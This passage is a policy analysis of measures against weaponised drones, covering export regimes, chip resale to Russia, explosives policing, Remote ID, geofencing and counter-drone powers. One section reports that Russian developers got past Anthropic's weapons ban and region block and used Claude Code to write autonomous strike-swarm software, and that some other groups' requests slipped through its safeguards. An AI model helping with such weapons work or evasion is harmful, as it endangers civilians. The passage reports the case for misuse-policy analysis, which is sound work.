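The best-known international limits on drone exports come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which a few governments set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* describes it as an informal, voluntary arrangement of 35 countries. The partners agree on common export guidelines, which cover both armed and unarmed drones, and apply them through national law.

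Category I of the Missile Technology Control Regime covers drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and partner governments start from a strong presumption against exporting them. Drones that can fly 300 km but cannot carry 500 kg fall into Category II, and governments decide case by case whether to export them. The regime does not control drones that fall into neither category, according to the US Bureau of Industry and Security.

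An MQ-9 Reaper, a large American military drone, is in Category I. A Shahed-type drone has the range for Category II, although its warhead weighs far less than 500 kg. A quadcopter that a cartel has adapted to drop explosives falls far short of both categories, and would even if it selected its own targets, because the thresholds depend only on range and payload.

The regime also depends on its members. Iran, which designed the Shahed, is not a member. Russia is a member but now builds Shaheds itself.

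The United States has loosened how it applies the rules. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review exports of advanced drones like those of fighter jets rather than missiles, the National Law Review reported. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that the change opened the way to selling Saudi Arabia more than 100 MQ-9s. This suggests that the earlier interpretation had held back some large sales, which is decent evidence that the regime can restrain governments, but not that it has any effect on small drones.

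China's controls matter more for consumer drones, because the Chinese company DJI makes about 70% of the world's supply. Since September 2023, China has required export licences for some drones and parts, and has banned exporters from selling any civilian drone they know is for military or terrorist use. An exporter can comply and still sell to a shop without knowing who the shop's customers are. JNIM's fleet in the Sahel consists mostly of DJI quadcopters.

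### The resale of Nvidia minicomputers

The small Nvidia computers in Russian drones show how hard it is to control a cheap civilian part. Nvidia ended direct sales to Russia in March 2022, according to Jackson (2026), *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*. More than four years later, the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia carried a Jetson Orin module, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

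CSIS examined Ukrainian military intelligence's database of foreign parts from Russian weapons. It found 705 parts relevant to AI in drones: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies based in the United States accounted for about 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory units, while Chinese companies accounted for less than 9% of the total.

Jackson found that by November 2026 the whole database held 6,377 component records, nine of which listed Nvidia as the manufacturer. One record may stand for a part that Russia uses in many drones, so the number of records is probably a poor measure of how many Nvidia parts Russia uses.

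Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, found from customs data that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. Most of the products were on US or EU sanctions lists. More than 300 companies supplied them, from countries including the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China, and most shipped only once. Finnish authorities have charged the head of one intermediary with violating sanctions.

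Companies that resell parts only once are a serious problem for enforcement. Investigators may trace a part to the company that resold it, but blacklisting that company prevents no further sales if it never planned to make any.

Export controls can stop most of a trade and still leave an army with enough parts for thousands of drones. If enforcement had blocked 90% of the trade Yle reported, the remaining €10 million would still have paid for 20,000 modules at €500 each. Yle's total covers all Nvidia products, however, and it is unclear how much of it was spent on small computers for drones.

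Controls can still make weapons more expensive. In 2025 the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies reported that Chinese prices for export-controlled goods sold to Russia had risen by 87% since 2021, compared with 9% for the same goods sold elsewhere. A markup that large matters to an army that buys parts by the hundred thousand, but it would add little to the total costs of a cell that wants two drones.

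Sellers can try to identify their customers, and EU exporters of certain sensitive goods must also forbid buyers, by contract, from re-exporting them to Russia. These checks depend on the buyer's honesty or the seller's persistence. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had used its AI model Claude to look for foreign middlemen and draft enquiries that concealed the intended users. The goods included magnetic sensors and oxygen systems for aircrew. A distributor receiving such an enquiry might have had no obvious reason to refuse.

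Customer checks are probably most promising for bulk orders, because few hobbyists need 500 identical computers. Such checks would inconvenience armies and their suppliers more than small groups. Customer checks don't depend on a drone having a pilot or a radio link, but checks on buyers of recognition hardware do little against drones that people steer by hand.

### Explosives and police work

For small groups, controlling explosives is often more useful than controlling drones. Every government already restricts military explosives, and many restrict the chemicals used to make homemade ones. These laws apply equally whether the explosive is carried by a piloted drone, by a self-directed one or in a bag.

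*The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) lists several plots that police stopped before any drone took off. In November 2025, Australian police arrested seven people in Queensland who had 20 kg of explosive material and a bomb mounted on a drone. In the United States, police arrested a man in 2024 for planning to attack a Nashville power station with a drone carrying explosives, and in 2011 they arrested another who had wanted to fly three such drones into the Pentagon and the Capitol. Both American suspects had tried to get explosives from undercover FBI agents.

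This evidence is better than the evidence for most measures aimed at drones themselves, but the sample is biased. The failed plots that become public are the ones police discovered, and a suspect who relied on undercover agents for explosives might never have found any otherwise. Paterson and Khalil also count plots that got further. In 2021, attackers flew explosive drones over the guards and reached the home of Iraq's prime minister.

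### Free software

Most drones need an autopilot, the program that keeps the aircraft stable and follows a route. Volunteers and companies publish good autopilots and object detectors free of charge for hobbyists, farmers and researchers. Because nobody sells these programs, there is no customer to check. US export rules also generally do not cover software published for anyone to download.

Developers could write a ban on use in weapons into their licences, but the standard definition of open-source software rules out restrictions on how people use it. They could also enforce a ban only against users they could find and sue. Joseph Redmon, who created one of the best-known families of object detectors, stopped computer vision research in 2020, partly because of its military uses, but other people continued developing the detectors.

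AI models with public weights raise the same difficulty. CSIS reports that Russia builds military applications on foreign models of this kind, including Meta's Llama and China's Qwen and DeepSeek. Meta's licence prohibits military use, with exceptions for the United States and some allies, but Meta cannot switch off a downloaded copy.

Liezenga and colleagues found that detectors without military training data performed badly on military scenes, so a shortage of such data could limit their use. The limit is weak for vehicles that appear in Ukraine, where both armies publish enormous amounts of combat footage. It may be stronger for places with fewer cameras.

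Commercial recognition software is easier to restrict, as long as its makers can keep it secure, since export licences don't prevent theft. Anthropic reported that Russian hackers stole a complete proprietary development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. The hackers also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components.

### What Anthropic found in September 2026

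A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, which the publisher of a free program cannot do. Anthropic prohibits using Claude to develop weapons and blocks access from Russia. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how developers in Russia nevertheless used Claude to write software for a swarm of FPV attack drones.

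The developers started the project, which they called "DronDoc" or "Serafim", in mid-May 2026. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and test several programs. One let the drones share information and keep coordinating if some failed. Another handled terminal guidance. A small onboard language model would control whether a drone attacked, observed or returned to base. The developers also worked on locating enemy drone operators and detecting sounds.

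According to Anthropic, the onboard model could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval, which would make the drone self-directed. The developers trained image-recognition software on footage of fighting in Ukraine, with separate categories for enemy and friendly objects. They repeatedly used a point in Donetsk Oblast for their demonstration strike.

They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic reports no flights or attacks using it. Detectors can perform badly in unfamiliar conditions, so a simulated swarm is still far from one that reliably tells enemy soldiers from friendly ones, though even an unreliable one could kill people.

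Anthropic thinks the developers were a small freelance team with links to a regional university, not a Russian state body. They claimed funding from the defence ministry and two state technology programmes, but Anthropic could not verify this. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance work. Most of the group's requests were innocent, which helps explain why such projects are hard to spot.

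Anthropic found the project through its own investigations into suspected weapons development, but does not disclose what first made it suspicious. It banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. It has also added automatic filters for requests about weapons and powerful explosives. In its weapons cases generally, Anthropic shared findings with other AI companies if the same people had used their services.

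The developers had made considerable progress before the bans. Claude Code had saved the programs in their project files, so the bans could not remove them. In a separate case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude while adapting an open-source autopilot for a guided rocket, whose test flight apparently failed. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of that group's requests, and the group had already built simulation tools that work offline.

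Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that Anthropic published no broader figures on the scale of misuse, so it is impossible to calculate how often the company catches this kind of work. Anthropic selected the cases and has an interest in appearing vigilant, but it admitted that its safeguards had failed in several of them, which a purely promotional account would probably have left out.

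The effect of a ban depends on what the developers can use instead. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that a year earlier the models "just wouldn't be as good" at optimising software for drones and missiles, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which included engineering a simulated drone to strike a moving target, also found steady progress. If freely downloadable models are some months behind, a ban is still useful, but it only delays the developers by roughly that long.

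AI companies' rules can make it harder to write the software for a self-directed drone, but they do nothing to stop a cartel pilot from flying an unmodified quadcopter, because that requires no new software.

### Registration, identification and flight limits

In the United States, owners must register drones that weigh more than 250 grams, and lighter ones if they use them for business. Registered drones generally have to broadcast an identification signal, known as Remote ID, that gives the positions of the drone and its control station. Anyone nearby can receive the signal, but only the authorities can match it to the registered owner. The Federal Aviation Administration has enforced this rule since March 2024.

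EU law is similar. In February 2026, the registration threshold for most operations was 250 grams (DroneXL, 2026). Operators of lighter drones with cameras usually have to register too, unless the drone is a toy. Most new drones above 250 grams must broadcast an identification signal.

The European Commission's *New plan to counter drone threats* (2026) would tighten these rules. The Commission planned to propose a Drone Security Package by the end of September 2026 that would require registration and identification for drones weighing more than 100 grams, according to Unmanned Airspace. The drones would also be unable to take off without an operator's identification number. These requirements would not be binding until the EU adopted the package and it took effect.

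Registration and identification mainly help police deal with careless people. US authorities recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around World Cup venues by 20 June 2026, nine days into the tournament, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). If, say, 570 of those drones had broadcast a valid identity, police could have contacted their owners and concentrated on the rest, though none of those might have been hostile.

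The evidence that requiring drones to broadcast an identifying signal exposes determined offenders is weak. Paterson and Khalil count about 350 drone intrusions at 100 US military installations in 2024, and note that weeks of investigation failed to identify the operators. An attacker can use a drone that does not broadcast, which leaves police with no identifier to look up. A drone that flies itself can still comply with the rules, because sending the signal does not require a pilot.

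Some manufacturers have also programmed their drones not to enter sensitive areas, a practice known as *geofencing*. In 2017 DJI blocked flights over parts of Iraq and Syria while the Islamic State was using its drones there. The effect is hard to judge because the group was losing territory at the same time.

In November 2025 DJI announced that it would remove hard limits worldwide and rely on warnings. Paterson and Khalil treat this as a basic weakness of rules that need a manufacturer's cooperation, but they overstate the law when they say the US and EU require geofencing. US rules have never required it, and EU rules require many drones to alert the pilot near a restricted zone but not necessarily to stop the flight.

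Hard limits could in principle stop a self-directed drone, because they do not depend on a pilot's good behaviour or on a radio link. However, people who build or modify their own drones can leave the limits out of the software. The limits are still useful against an impulsive offender with an ordinary drone, so DJI's decision is a real loss.

### Counter-drone defence and who may use it

Defending a site involves detecting a drone, working out whether it is a threat and, if necessary, stopping it. Some detectors pick up radio signals, while others, such as radar, cameras and microphones, detect the aircraft itself. Defenders can stop a drone by interfering with its radio link or navigation, taking control of it, or catching or destroying it.

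A fibre-optic drone communicates through its cable, and a self-directed drone may send no signals at all. If a site relies only on radio detection, its operators could wrongly assume that no drones are nearby when the receiver picks up nothing, which might be worse than knowing they had no detector. Corpi reports that the appearance of fibre-optic drones in Sinaloa has led Mexico to build a fleet of surveillance drones.

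No single kind of sensor is sufficient, so Paterson and Khalil recommend layering several. They explain that this is expensive because each system covers a small area and needs constant monitoring, while almost any crowd could be a target. Defenders can protect a stadium for an afternoon far more easily than every market in a city. Simple precautions such as shelter and a rehearsed evacuation are cheaper and work regardless of how the drone navigates.

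Most equipment for jamming or disabling drones is dangerous to other people if used carelessly. A falling drone can injure bystanders, and radio interference can disrupt phones or aircraft. US law therefore generally forbids private citizens and companies to jam or disable drones, even above their own property.

The US Departments of Justice and Homeland Security have had authority to counter drones since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions*. The SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 extended similar powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. An interim rule that took effect on 1 July 2026 sets the conditions for using those powers.

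Under the rule, officers with basic certification may detect drones and issue warnings, and those with advanced certification may also disable them (HSToday, *New Federal Counter-Drone Rule Gives Local Police and Corrections Agencies Authority*). Agencies may use only authorised technology. They must also obtain airspace approval, alert air traffic control in real time, report each time they disable a drone and protect privacy, according to AAAE (2026), an association of airport executives. Each agency needs a written policy and a designated official to approve operations.

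The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issued several decisions to support the new framework, including one on jamming. CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, has asked the FCC to reconsider four of them and argues that one departs from the commission's own interpretation of jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). Phone companies have a commercial interest in clear airwaves, but people also need them to call an ambulance during an attack.

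Other countries are also widening these powers. Britain gave its police more authority over drones in 2021, after sightings closed Gatwick Airport in 2018. Germany has moved to let its armed forces disable drones over domestic critical infrastructure. Australia, however, still bans jammers, with narrow exceptions. An EU plan for a continent-wide detection network, often called the Drone Wall, had stalled by March 2026, according to Paterson and Khalil. Its planners had Russian incursions in mind, and it might be of little use against drones launched from inside the EU.

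Good evidence shows that armies can shoot down large numbers of drones when they have enough equipment and practice. The evidence for police is much weaker. The US powers are only months old, and an event without an attack may have been safe because of the defences or because nobody planned one.

### UN measures against terrorist use

In August 2017, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2370, which condemns the flow of drones and their components to the Islamic State, al-Qaeda and associated groups. The resolution also repeats a binding duty from 2001 that requires every state to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists. Much of the rest urges states to act but does not specify which drone sales they must prevent.

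The Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee gave more detailed advice in its 2023 Abu Dhabi guiding principles, which encourage governments to assess the risk, regulate drones, work with manufacturers and respect human rights when they respond. The principles are not binding, which probably made it easier for the committee's members to agree on them.

Both documents are addressed to governments, which then have to impose duties on sellers and users. They apply regardless of how a drone is steered, but they are only as effective as the national laws that implement them. A state with little control over its borders may accept every principle and still be unable to stop a shipment of quadcopters.

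The number of armed groups using drones has risen sharply since 2017, though it might have risen even more without these measures. There seems to be no published evidence that either document prevented a particular transfer.

Neither document clearly covers cartels. The UN has no agreed general definition of terrorism, so governments decide for themselves whether a criminal group counts as terrorist. A broad definition would cover more armed gangs but would also make it easier for a government to treat its political opponents' cameras and drones as terrorist equipment.

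### The cost to lawful users

Most people who have to follow these rules have no intention of attacking anyone. Some of the drones farmers use to spray crops carry tens of kilograms, so a strict payload limit would affect farmers before it affected a gang with a small quadcopter. In Germany, volunteers fly thermal cameras over meadows to find young deer before the mowers arrive. A ban on thermal cameras would make night flights harder for insurgents, but it would also end this work.

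Rescue services could lose equipment they rely on. The FCC added DJI to its list of security risks in December 2025, which blocks the sale of new DJI models in the United States. Paterson and Khalil warn that this may hurt police forces and first responders that depend on DJI drones. By July 2026, the FCC was also considering measures on components from listed companies, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Jamming an intruder's drone at a disaster site could also ground the rescuers' drones.

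In the United States, a drone's identification signal gives the position of its control station, so a hostile crowd or an official who dislikes the coverage could use it to find the reporter flying the drone. Governments can also misuse flight restrictions. Police wanted a no-fly zone during the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, to keep news helicopters away, according to recordings obtained by the Associated Press. Rules could limit such misuse by requiring a stated reason and an end date for each restriction.

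Limits on software would hurt researchers most. Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested the kind of detectors that search-and-rescue teams use to find missing people, and *SULAND v2* tested landmine detectors. Making such programs harder to obtain would hinder this work, while armed groups could keep using copies already in circulation.

These burdens are easier to justify for measures aimed at a narrow, dangerous activity, such as explosives controls and checks on unusual bulk orders, than for broad bans on equipment that attackers can easily replace.

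### Measures against three kinds of drone

| Measure | Who must comply | Radio-controlled drone | Fibre-optic drone | Self-directed drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCR thresholds | Partner governments and their exporters | Affects only large or long-range drones | Almost no effect, because these drones are small and short-range | Affects only large or long-range drones |
| Export controls and customer checks | Manufacturers, distributors and resellers | Little effect on ordinary consumer models | Little effect on small purchases | Can raise the cost of onboard computers for armies; little effect on small purchases |
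| Explosives controls and police investigation | Sellers, buyers and police | Useful before launch | Useful before launch | Useful before launch |
| AI companies' usage rules | The companies and their customers | Little effect, because pilots can use existing software | Little effect, for the same reason | Can delay development, but not recall finished software |
| Registration and broadcast identification | Owners and manufacturers | Helps identify lawful and careless users | The same, if the drone broadcasts | The same, if the drone broadcasts |
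| Built-in flight limits | Manufacturers, where they choose or have to install them | Can stop careless or impulsive users | Little effect on custom-built drones | Works only if the limits remain in the software |
| Radio detection and jamming of the control link | Authorised agencies | Often useful | Cannot detect or break the cable link | Little use if the drone needs no link |
| Radar, cameras and physical interception | Authorised agencies | Useful over a small area | Useful over a small area | Useful over a small area |
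| Resolution 2370 and the Abu Dhabi principles | Governments | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
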